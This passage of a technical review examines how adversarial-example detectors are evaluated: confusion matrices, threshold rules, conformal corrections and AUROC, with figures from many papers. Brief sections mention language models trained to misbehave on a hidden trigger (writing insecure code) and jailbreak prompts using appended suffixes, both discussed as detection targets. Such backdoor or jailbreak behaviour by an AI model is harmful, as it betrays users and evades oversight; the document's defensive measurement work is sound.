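|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 159 | 159 | 841 | 50% | 84% |
| Threshold lowered to 0.5 | 933 | 67 | 309 | 691 | 62% | 81% |
| Clean mean rises to 0.5 | 841 | 159 | 309 | 691 | 57% | 77% |
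| Adversarial mean falls to 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 159 | 841 | 33% | 67% |

A badly placed threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so both rows of the matrix change. A change in the clean inputs affects only the clean row, and a different attack affects only the adversarial row. For example, lowering the threshold to 0.5 and raising the mean clean score to 0.5 both increase the false positive rate from 16% to 31%, but only the lower threshold also reduces misses. Moving a badly placed threshold back corrects the problem completely. If the clean inputs or the attack have changed, the clean and adversarial scores overlap more than before, and adjusting the threshold can only change how the extra errors are split between false positives and misses.

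Changes in clean inputs can greatly raise a detector's false positive rate. Kim and colleagues' detector, for example, wrongly flagged the great majority of heavily compressed photographs. Other changes have little effect. *Shapes are not enough* trained its detectors entirely on simulated particle collisions and then ran them on real ones, recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at CERN. On average, the detectors passed almost the same share of real events as of simulated ones, about 80% even at strict thresholds. The rate varied more between trained detectors on the real events, so an operator with a single detector could be less sure of it.

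Some of the variation in the clean row is due to chance. *PASA* (2024) measures false positive rates again on test images because a threshold set for a given rate on validation images is very unlikely to produce exactly the same rate on test images. Xu and colleagues aimed for at most 5% and got 8.33% on ImageNet. With roughly 450 clean ImageNet images in each half of the data, chance could explain a gap of about 3 points, so this result is borderline. The matrix alone can't show whether the gap came from chance or from a real difference between the halves.

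### Pooled and per-attack matrices

The adversarial row usually combines several attacks that the detector catches at very different rates. For feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 84.5%. The rate for each attack is below, with the accuracy the detector would have on a balanced set whose adversarial examples all came from that attack, at the measured false positive rate of 4.93%. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that alters the label. JSMA changes a few pixels a lot.

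| Attack | Successful examples flagged | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 58% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 75% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 86% |
| JSMA, two versions | 83.7% and 88.5% | 89% and 92% |
| Carlini-Wagner, six versions | 98.1% to 100% | 97% to 98% |
| All eleven pooled | 84.5% | 90% |

The published rates imply that the test half contained 543 successful adversarial examples, of which the detector missed 84. FGSM and BIM accounted for only 88 of the 543 examples but 56 of the 84 misses. Someone reading only the pooled matrix would see that the detector missed roughly one attack in six, but not that it missed four in five FGSM attacks.

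The pooled detection rate of 84.5% also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Six of the eleven are versions of Carlini-Wagner, which this detector nearly always catches. Averaging the versions within each of the five attack families, and then counting each family once, gives a detection rate of about 68%. Neither figure is the true rate, because nobody knows what mix of attacks a deployed detector would face, and an attacker who can choose will use whatever works best.

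A separate matrix for each attack solves this without extra work. The clean row is the same for every attack, so a paper needs to report only one false positive rate and a detection rate for each attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports its MNIST and CIFAR-10 results this way.

### Which clean images raise false alarms

The clean row is a mixture too. The best-supported pattern is that detectors flag the clean images that the classifier finds hard.

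The most direct evidence comes from *AdvCheck* (2023), which ran detectors on two groups of 500 images that a CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong with no attacker involved. One group came from the classifier's training images, and the other had simulated weather effects. Existing detectors flagged around 70% of these images on average, and the paper's new detector flagged up to 97%. The paper counts these flags as successes, but in a confusion matrix they are false positives. If a classifier gets 8% of clean images wrong, flagging those images at these rates would add 5.6 to 7.8 percentage points to the false positive rate. The true addition may be smaller, because an image that a classifier still gets wrong after training on it is probably harder than a typical misclassified image.

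Clean images that the classifier labels correctly but with little confidence are also at risk of false alarms. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) had its detector discard more and more inputs and measured the classifier's accuracy on the remaining clean images. The accuracy rose because the discarded images included clean ones that the classifier was unsure about. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) describes one such false alarm. Its detector filters out noise and flags an image if the label changes. Filtering changed the label of one ambiguous clean photograph to "lemon". The paper also attributes some of the detector's misses to ambiguous images.

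Do these images trouble one particular detector, or any detector of the same type? *Shapes are not enough* tested this by training the detector ten times from different random starting points and counting how often each clean event was flagged. If every event had the same chance $p$ of a false alarm in each run, the expected number flagged in exactly $k$ of the 10 runs, out of $N$ events, would be

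$$E_k = N \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

With 10,000 clean events, ten training runs and a false positive rate of 5%, for example, about 105 events should be flagged exactly three times by chance. In one of the study's two datasets, significantly more events than expected were flagged two, three or four times. So the detector tends to flag some clean events whatever its starting point, although an event flagged in three of the ten runs still passed in the other seven. The test doesn't show what these events have in common. It works for any detector that is quick enough to train repeatedly.

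A detector that compares an input with training images of the same label has fewer images to use when the label is rare, so it will probably raise more false alarms on rare classes. The usual datasets are unsuitable for testing this, because the classes are equal in size in CIFAR-10 and nearly equal in MNIST.

One response is to set the hard images aside. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which works with chest X-rays, reports detecting up to 100% of attacked images when low-confidence images are also discarded. But a doctor still has to look at the discarded X-rays as well as the flagged ones. The false positive rate will understate this work unless the matrix counts discarded clean images as flagged or gives them their own column. The paper's breakdown for one model also selects cases by how far the prediction for the original image was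 from the correct class. An operator has neither the original of an attacked image nor its correct class, and would have to rely on the classifier's confidence.

### Wrong and passed

The confusion matrix records whether the detector recognised attacks. Someone who acts on the classifier's labels needs to know whether a wrong label got through, which requires a second table with rows for whether the classifier was right or wrong and columns for the detector's decision.

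In the running example at threshold 1.645, suppose the classifier is right about 920 of the 1,000 clean images and wrong about all 1,000 adversarial ones. Suppose also that the detector flags 32 (40%) of the 80 clean images the classifier gets wrong. The other 18 of its 50 false alarms are then images the classifier gets right.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 18 | 902 |
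| Classifier wrong | 671 | 409 |

The harm comes from the 409 misclassified images that the detector passed. Of these, 361 are missed attacks and 48 are the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which count as true negatives in the confusion matrix. Of the 50 false positives, 32 were useful warnings about a wrong label, but in the other 18 the detector did harm by holding back a correct label.

The table also gives the accuracy of the labels that a user receives. Without the detector, 46% of the 2,000 labels are right, compared with 69% of the labels for the 1,311 images that pass it. On the clean images, the improvement is smaller, from 92% to 95%. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* measured the same quantity on a mixture of half clean and half adversarial images. The classifier's accuracy started a little under 50% and improved significantly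 as the detector discarded more images.

Some systems are built around this second table. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) treats detecting a classifier's natural and adversarial errors as a single problem, so "positive" means "wrong". In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) label each image using two measures of similarity and release the label only if the two agree. A wrong label is released only when both measures produce that same wrong label.

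In some systems, the classifier may still correctly label an adversarial image that the detector misses. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector by Grosse and colleagues that adds a label for adversarial images to the classifier itself. On MNIST, against an attacker unaware of the defence, it flagged 98.5% of the attacks and gave the right digit for half of the rest. The miss rate was therefore 1.5%, but only about 0.75% of the attacks ended in a wrong label.

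Failed attacks are also easier to place here. They belong in the top row, where a pass does the user no harm.

Which table matters more depends on what happens after an image is flagged. If a person labels the flagged images, flagging a misclassified clean image is useful. If the operator uses flags to identify malicious clients and shut them out, a possibility Xu and colleagues raise, the same flag leads the operator to punish an innocent customer, so the false positive rate over all clean images is the relevant measure.

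### Checking a matrix with formal verification

Joosse used an SMT solver to look for wrong-and-passed images without running an attack. This program takes a set of equations and inequalities and either finds a solution or proves that none exists. Joosse wrote a small MNIST classifier and its detector as such a set, then used the solver to check, for each of 200 test images, whether any image within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.002 would both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

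The thesis compares the solver's answers with ordinary confusion matrices for nine detectors, each tested on 9,540 clean images and 9,540 FGSM examples. The best detector missed two FGSM examples and raised no false alarms, an accuracy of 99.99%, but the solver found an undetected adversarial example near every one of the 200 images. The detector with the second-most misses, 3,249, had such examples near only 116 of the images. Across the nine detectors, those that missed fewer FGSM examples tended to have undetected examples near more of the images (correlation −0.80). Joosse concludes that the detectors had overfitted to FGSM.

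That may be right, but the size of the changes could also explain the result. The FGSM examples had a budget of 0.1, fifty times the distance that the solver was allowed. Near those 200 images, the solver found no correctly classified image that the best detector would flag. A detector that flags almost nothing so close to a clean image will also miss the adversarial examples there. The result also required a classifier so fragile that a change of 0.002, about half of one grey level, could fool it on all 200 images, and saving the altered images as ordinary files might undo some of the attacks. Under either explanation, the almost perfect matrix from 19,080 test images gave no information about changes smaller than those in the test.

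## Choosing the threshold

A detector only produces scores, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the system flags an input. They usually try candidate thresholds on the tuning set and keep the best one. Selection rules define "best" differently, and some need no adversarial examples.

### Rules that need attacked images

The most obvious rule is to take the threshold with the highest accuracy on a balanced tuning set. The evaluator sorts the scores, tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. In the running example, this gives a threshold of 1.0, halfway between the clean and adversarial means.

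Another rule maximizes Youden's index, the detection rate minus the false positive rate:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

On a balanced set, accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR, which equals $(J+1)/2$, so the two rules give the same threshold. They can differ only on unbalanced sets, where accuracy gives more weight to the larger group while $J$ weights both equally. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), which tests programs that tell AI-generated art from human art, maximises $J$ by maximising "balanced accuracy", the mean of TPR and TNR regardless of the mix. The researchers tried 99 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Such a grid works only if the scores are spread across it. For example, feature squeezing's MNIST threshold of 0.0029 would have fallen below the lowest value.

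A third rule sets the threshold where the false positive rate equals the miss rate. In the running example this is 1.0 again, but only because the two score curves have the same width. If the adversarial scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, this rule would put the threshold at 0.67, with both error rates at 25%. The accuracy rule would put it at 1.24, with 11% false alarms and 35% misses. An operator would probably have little reason to want the two error rates to be equal.

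All three rules count a percentage point of false alarms as exactly as bad as a point of misses. They also make the threshold depend on the attack in the tuning set. Here is the running example with a less detectable and a more detectable attack added, next to a threshold of 1.645, which 5% of clean images exceed:

| Adversarial mean | Threshold with highest accuracy | False positive rate | Detection rate | Detection rate at 1.645 |
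|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 26% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 64% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2% | 98% | 99% |

The accuracy rule lets the detector flag more clean images when the attack is harder to detect. An evaluator who tunes on the first attack gets a detector that flags nearly a third of ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone uses that attack. Someone also has to choose the attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which concerns attacks that send long series of similar queries, tuned its thresholds on clean queries and one attack, chosen arbitrarily to test how well the thresholds would carry over to others.

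### The default of 0.5

Many trained detectors output a probability that the input is adversarial and flag the input if that probability is above 0.5. The combined detector in *Unity is strength* works this way. The rule needs no tuning set, which is presumably why it is popular.

It is really the accuracy rule again, applied to the training data. If the probabilities are right for the mix of images in training, flagging above 0.5 means flagging whatever is more likely adversarial than clean, and that minimizes the number of errors on that mix. The threshold therefore depends on the training ratio. In the running example, with $r$ adversarial images for each clean one, an ideal detector would output a probability $p$ for score $s$ such that

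$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2s - 2 + \ln r$$

The score at which the default threshold, $p = 0.5$, falls depends on the ratio of clean to adversarial images. With equal numbers of each, it falls at 1.0. With ten clean images for each adversarial one, it falls at 2.15, where the detector flags 1.6% of clean images and catches 44% of attacks. With five adversarial images for each clean one, it falls at 0.20, where the detector flags 42% of clean images and catches 96% of attacks.

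*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* found the default threshold of 0.5 too strict for a pair of deepfake detectors. A picture was labelled fake if either detector's output exceeded 0.5, so a picture with outputs of 0.3 and 0.2 passed, although both outputs were weak evidence of a fake. The researchers added a rule that also labels a picture fake when both outputs exceed a lower threshold. They chose 0.04 because it gave the largest net gain in correct answers on 7,000 pictures, raising accuracy from 78.0% to 84.6%. But 5,000 of those pictures were fakes, which favours a low threshold, because catching one more percent of the fakes gains 50 correct answers while flagging one more percent of the real pictures loses 20. If most of the pictures were genuine, the same calculation could favour a higher threshold.

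### A quantile of the clean scores

Xu and colleagues rejected the accuracy rule for feature squeezing. They argued that real inputs are mostly benign, so a detector with high accuracy and a high false positive rate would be useless for many security tasks. Instead, they chose to tolerate a false positive rate of 5% and looked for the threshold that gives it.

They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images in the first half of their data exceeded it, without using the attacked images, and then measured the false positive rate on the clean images in the second half:

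| Dataset | Clean images per half (approx.) | Threshold | False positive rate on the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 0.0029 | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 550 | 1.1402 | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 450 | 1.2128 | 8.33% |

This rule fixes one error rate but does not control the other. One of the squeezers tested on CIFAR-10 reduces each colour to a single bit, which damages clean photographs so badly that the threshold had to be 1.9997 out of a possible 2. At that threshold, the squeezer caught 1.3% of the successful attacks. Median smoothing needed a threshold of only 1.13 and caught 84%.

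The 5% is also a choice, and a generous one. For a comparison with another detector, Xu and colleagues raised their thresholds until the false positive rate was 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. Detection of successful attacks fell from 98% to 79% and from 85% to 62%. (Those two false positive rates correspond to about two and seven clean images, so they are rough.)

It is now common to set the threshold at a quantile of the detector's scores on clean images. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) reconstruct each image from the classifier's internal representation of the predicted class and flag the image if the reconstruction is too far from the original. Their threshold is the 95th percentile of these distances on clean validation images. They didn't tune it, and they note that the best value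 depends on how likely an attack is. Finding that value requires a calculation that includes the prevalence of attacks and the harm from missed attacks and false alarms.

The clean images used to set the threshold must be new to the detector. In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) train a network to give low values to clean images and high values to attacked ones, then set the threshold at a percentile of the values for 200 of the clean training images. Training has pushed those values down, so the threshold will probably be too low for new images and the false positive rate higher than intended.

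A related shortcut replaces the percentile with the mean of the clean scores plus $k$ standard deviations. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this, and *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* recommends a similar rule as an approximation when nobody has picked a threshold by hand. If the scores follow a normal curve, $k = 2.33$ gives a false positive rate of 1%, but detector scores often don't follow one. Feature squeezing scores, for example, bunch near zero with a long tail. An exponential curve has roughly that shape, and for it the same $k$ gives a rate of 3.6%. Counting the clean images above the threshold measures the false positive rate without assuming any shape.

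The intrusion-detection paper also requires the threshold to be at least a set multiple of the highest clean score in the tuning data. This may prevent false alarms, but a single unusual input can then determine the threshold.

### How much of the ImageNet gap is chance

The ImageNet rate is 3.3 points above the target. Sampling error enters such a comparison twice, once when 450 images set the threshold and again when another 450 measure the result. The standard deviation of the difference is about

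$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{450}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The gap is 2.3 times that. The detector flagged 37 or 38 images, where 22 or 23 would be typical. Counting the possible random splits of 900 images gives a 2% to 3% chance of overshooting this far. With three datasets, the chance that at least one would overshoot this far is 7% to 9%. Bad luck could explain the result, though this is somewhat unlikely.

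A random split shouldn't create a systematic difference between the halves, but Xu and colleagues may have added to the gap by choosing the combination of squeezers with the best detection rate, apparently on the second half. A threshold that is slightly too low by chance catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. Choosing the combination with the highest detection rate therefore favours thresholds that are too low, which would raise the false positive rate even with no change to the clean images.

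### The order-statistic correction

If exactly 5% of the clean tuning images score above the threshold, the false positive rate on new clean images will average slightly more than 5%. With 100 tuning scores, for example, the threshold is the 95th lowest, so that five are higher. A new clean score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps below, between and above the 100 scores. Six of those gaps are above the threshold, so the average false positive rate is 6/101, or 5.9%.

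The correction comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that draws guarantees from such rankings. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, apply it to a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. For $n$ clean tuning scores and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

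(the brackets mean rounding up). With 100 scores and a target of 5%, $k$ is 96, four scores are higher, and the average rate is 5/101, just under 5%. If $k$ exceeds $n$, the tuning set is too small for the target, and the only safe threshold flags nothing. With 450 images the uncorrected rule averages 5.1%, so the missing correction explains almost none of the ImageNet gap.

The guarantee is an average over all possible tuning sets. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that an operator has only one tuning set and wants a guarantee for that one. For a continuous score, the actual false positive rate of a threshold set this way varies across tuning sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that even with 1,600 tuning images and a target of 1%, the actual rate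 can exceed 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, this happens about 3% of the time.

Yun and colleagues measured this variation on CIFAR-10. They set the threshold with clean samples of different sizes, 100 times for each size, and checked each threshold on the same 5,000 other images:

| Clean tuning images | Mean false positive rate | Standard deviation | Exceeded in 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
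| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

The results for small samples match the theory well. For 2,500 images, the theory gives 0.44 points but the measured value was 0.25, presumably because the draws came from one pool of 5,000 and overlapped heavily. When the threshold was set on all 5,000 images, the detector flagged 279 of the 5,000 others, or 5.58%, which is compatible with the target.

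An operator who wants more than a guarantee about the average false positive rate can allow fewer tuning images above the threshold. With 450 images, allowing 14 above it instead of 21 makes it at least 95% likely that the true rate is below 5%. This raises the threshold, so the detector misses more attacks. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a paper on control systems, suggests using the same Beta distribution beforehand to decide how much data to collect. Setting a separate threshold for each label, as in the verifier described earlier, takes more data. With ten equally common labels, each threshold is set using a tenth of the images, so each label's false positive rate is about three times as uncertain.

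A threshold set on clean images can flag too many of them if the clean inputs later change. Yun and colleagues added strong random noise, up to 32/255, to clean images and kept only those that the classifier still labelled as before. A threshold set to flag 5% of clean images then flagged 17.5%, and one set for 1% flagged 12.4%, a larger increase in proportion. Noise of 8/255 hardly changed either rate. In a separate test with five kinds of altered image, setting a new threshold on clean images altered in the same way brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

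Attacks hidden among the supposedly clean tuning images have the opposite effect: they tend to make the threshold too cautious, for reasons that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains. If 3% of the tuning images in the running example were adversarial, the 5% threshold would rise from 1.64 to 1.83. The false positive rate would fall from 5% to 3.4%, but the detection rate would also fall, from 64% to 57%.

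### How many clean images a low rate needs

Setting a threshold for a low rate takes fewer images than checking that it works:

| Target false positive rate | Fewest tuning images for the corrected rule | Test images to show the rate is below target, if the detector flags none | Test images to measure the rate to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9,500 |
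| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 96,000 |

The last two columns are for 95% confidence. The third column is a best case, since a detector whose false-alarm rate is exactly 1% would produce no false alarms on 299 clean images only one time in twenty. The last column is more realistic for a threshold whose false-alarm rate is close to the target.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which is just enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided that the evaluator hasn't used any of them for tuning. At a rate of 0.1%, those images would produce about ten false alarms, which is compatible with any true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. A claim of 0.1% based on a few hundred clean images depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail of the score distribution, where there is no data.

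### Choosing on the data one reports

Suppose an evaluator tests ten versions of a detector on 100 attacked images, and each version would catch 85% of attacks in the long run. Each version's score has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 90% on average, and the evaluator will report that score in the paper. In practice the versions are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller, but the best score is never too low on average.

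Choosing the threshold on the same images used to measure accuracy also inflates the result. If a detector's scores have the same distribution on clean and attacked images, its true accuracy on an equal mix of the two is 50% at every threshold. But in a test on 100 clean and 100 attacked images, the best threshold for those images will show an accuracy of about 54% on average.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (November 2025) presents a detector, SWM-AED, that slides a dark square across the image and measures the classifier's uncertainty, averaged over all the positions. The researchers plotted accuracy against threshold for the attacks they were evaluating, and singled out 0.1, the default, because accuracy there was above 75% for most of them. They describe no separate tuning set, so those accuracies are tuning results, though a single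 round number for all the attacks can't have been fitted very closely to any of them.

A bigger problem with the paper's detailed results is that the researchers tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best outcome. The published precision and recall are consistent with 100 attacked and 100 clean images per attack, which lets us calculate the false alarm rates. With a 96%-accurate classifier and a mask of 7 × 7 pixels, they range from 5% of clean images for JSMA to 56% for BIM. That spread is too wide to be due to chance at one fixed threshold. An operator has to choose one threshold before knowing which attack will come, so would not get this set of results.

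With a weaker classifier, choosing the threshold by accuracy is almost random. Against BIM, the most accurate threshold caught 94% of the attacks and flagged 91% of the clean images. Against OnePixel, an attack that changes a single pixel, the most accurate threshold caught 11% and flagged 9%. The accuracies were 51.5% and 51%, no better than the useless detector would reach if its threshold were chosen the same way.

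The solution is to choose the threshold, the settings and the detector itself on the tuning set, and then to run the test set once. The art-detector study chose its threshold this way and locked it before any of the tests. This rule is easier to break for settings than for thresholds, because the experiments used to choose settings seem preliminary.

### A 2% target from 100 clean images

The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) shows that the clean-quantile rule can work well but depends on having the right clean images. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a larger model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers inserted one into a vision-language model and used 100 attacked images to find the 256 features that attacks activate most.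 An image's score is the average number of these features active per patch. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores of 100 clean images, for a target false positive rate of 2%.

They describe the procedure as ensuring that at most 2% of clean samples are flagged, but it can't ensure that with 100 tuning images. Two of the 100 scores lie above the threshold, so three of the 101 gaps formed by the scores do too. The average rate is therefore 3/101, or about 3%, and a particular threshold could easily flag a larger share.

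The tests used three attacks on three collections of images, two general and one medical, with 100 clean and 100 attacked images each time. The version of the detector that combines three layers of the model caught 91% to 100% of the attacked images when the tuning and test images came from the same collection. The precision figures imply that it flagged between 0 and 5 of the 100 clean images, 2.2 on average. Even 5 is unremarkable, because a threshold set on 100 images would flag 5 or more clean images in over a fifth of such tests.

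When the tuning images came from a different collection, the same version still caught 90% to 100% of the attacks, but it flagged from 1 to 22 of the 100 clean images, 7.8 on average. A version that uses a single layer flagged 41 clean medical images in one test after tuning on general images. A simpler detector, which works on the raw activations, flagged all 100 clean images as well as every attack in two tests after tuning on medical images.

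Scores can also shift downward. In another test on medical images, the new images had lower scores overall, so the threshold was too high, and the single-layer version missed 34 of the 100 attacks while flagging only one clean image. With a different attack, the clean and attacked scores sometimes overlapped so much that no threshold would have helped.

The general-to-medical pair of collections did much better than the rest, with one false alarm for each attack. The researchers had also used that pair to decide which layers to use and how many features to count. They don't mention using separate images for those preliminary experiments, so the good result may be partly due to selection.

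### Tuning against unforeseen threats

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether it is worth putting some attacks in the tuning set when the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. It studies monitors, programs that decide whether to reject a classifier's answer. A monitor should reject wrong answers and accept correct ones, whether or not anyone has tampered with the input.

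They combined three image datasets, two classifiers for each and four scoring methods, which gave 24 monitors. Each monitor faced nine threats one at a time: three kinds of image with labels the classifier had never learned, three ordinary changes (brightness, pixelation and blur), and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool). For each of these 216 cases, they set the threshold with four different tuning sets and tested it on separate images:

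- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and the threat in question;
- ordinary images and the eight other threats;
- ordinary images and all nine.

They first chose thresholds by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In 116 of the 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected everything. F1 doesn't count correct acceptances, so rejecting every image scores well when most of the tuning images should be rejected. If 90% of them should be, the F1 is 0.95. They then tried F1 on a rebalanced tuning set and, separately, the g-mean, $\sqrt{\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}}$, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

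The best tuning set combined ordinary images with the actual threat. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse. Once those eight were in the tuning set, including the actual threat made no significant difference, apparently because the others outweighed it.

For an unknown threat, tuning on the eight other threats helped when the threshold was chosen by rebalanced F1 but hurt when it was chosen by the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better combination for each tuning set. Ordinary images with the g-mean did better when the results were judged by g-mean ($p = 3 \times 10^{-10}$), and there was no significant difference when they were judged by F1 ($p = 0.2$). They recommend tuning on ordinary images alone when the threat is unknown. The tiny $p$-value shows that the advantage was consistent but doesn't measure its size, and the 216 cases aren't independent because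 they share monitors and images.

They attribute this to the mix of threats, which spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers. A blurred photograph that the classifier still gets right may have a high score, and the g-mean rule raises the threshold to accept it. A narrower selection, perhaps only attacks, might work better, but they leave that to future work.

The result applies only partly to attack detectors. The g-mean rule needs both images to accept and images to reject, and the "ordinary images only" tuning set had both because it included images the classifier got wrong. Someone tuning an attack detector on clean images has no adversarial examples, so they have to set the threshold at a quantile of the clean images' scores, unless they use the misclassified images as stand-ins for attacks.

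Dang and colleagues also tested the usual quantile threshold, which accepts 95% of correct answers. With all four tuning sets, it did worse than the g-mean rule on F1 and g-mean, but better on precision and on the share of correct answers accepted. This is expected because the g-mean gives both error rates equal weight, while the 95% rule keeps one of them low. An operator with mostly clean traffic, the situation Xu and colleagues had in mind, would still have good reason to prefer the quantile.

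## Comparing detectors across all thresholds

A confusion matrix describes a detector at one threshold, which makes it hard to compare detectors tested at different ones. For example, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector by Metzen and colleagues and ran their own attack against it on CIFAR-10. The detector caught 81% of the attacks and flagged 28% of the clean images. The running example at threshold 1.645 catches 64% and flags 5%, so neither is better on both counts. If we lower the running example's threshold until it also flags 28% of clean images, it catches 92% of attacks. It is therefore better at that false positive rate, but it could be worse at another.

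### From scores to a curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve lets us compare detectors at every false positive rate. It plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold varies.

Suppose four adversarial images score 3.1, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.9, and five clean ones score 1.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.1. The evaluator starts with a threshold above all the scores, where the detector flags nothing and the curve is at the bottom left corner. The evaluator then lowers the threshold past one score at a time. Each adversarial score moves the curve up by a quarter, and each clean score moves it right by a fifth. The curve rises to a true positive rate of 50% (3.1 and 2.4), moves right to a false positive rate of 20% (1.9), rises to a true positive rate of 100% (1.6 and 0.9), and moves right along the top to the corner, where the detector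 flags everything. If a detector scored images at random, its curve would stay close to the diagonal.

With many images the steps merge into a smooth curve. For the running example it is

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\left(2 + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$.

### The area as a ranking probability

The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, the AUROC. In the small example, this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. It is also the fraction of pairs of one adversarial and one clean image in which the adversarial image has the higher score, 18 out of 20.

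This is no coincidence. Each step to the right adds a column to the area, and the column's height is the share of adversarial images that score above that clean image. Adding up the columns therefore gives the chance that a random adversarial example scores above a random clean input (a tie counts as half). In the running example, the difference between two such scores follows a normal curve with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

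$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.921$$

A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* used AUROC in 2016 because accuracy depends on the threshold, and different users will want different thresholds. Papers still commonly report AUROC as a main result. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs against four attacks on CIFAR-10, ranging from 0.880 for FGSM to 0.982 for PGD.

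### What 0.921 hides

The running example has an AUROC of 0.921, but at a false positive rate of 1% it catches only 37% of attacks. The table compares it with a real detector built by researchers at Anthropic. They had trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code. Their detector uses the model's activations to identify prompts that will trigger the bad behaviour. The researchers first reported AUROCs above 99% and added the detection rates later, in an online discussion about how to report such results.

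| | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.921 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| Anthropic's detector | about 0.99 | 96.8% | 89.5% | 25.6% |
| Two normal curves of equal width | 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

The last row shows the detection rates we would expect if the scores followed normal curves, as they do in the running example. The real detector does slightly better than expected at 5% and 1%, and much worse at 0.1%. Someone who extrapolated from the first two detection rates would have greatly overestimated the third, presumably because a few clean prompts had unusually high scores.

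In principle the gap can be much larger. A detector could give its highest scores to 1% of clean images and rank every adversarial example above the other 99%. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it would detect no adversarial examples at a false positive rate just under 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.921 could have any detection rate from 0% to 93% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Something close to this happens in practice. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On the model Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 against an attack that appends a chosen suffix to the request. With a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 11.4% of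 these attacks. If the scores of harmless prompts and attacks had followed normal curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant catching about 73%. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, MTK caught all of the attacks, because the scores it had missed were bunched just below the first threshold.

### Why the left-hand end matters

Because real inputs are mostly clean, even a false positive rate of 1% means about 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 images, and a rate of 50% would make the detector useless. Yet in the running example, 54% of the area under the curve comes from false positive rates above 50%, and only 0.3% comes from rates up to 1%.

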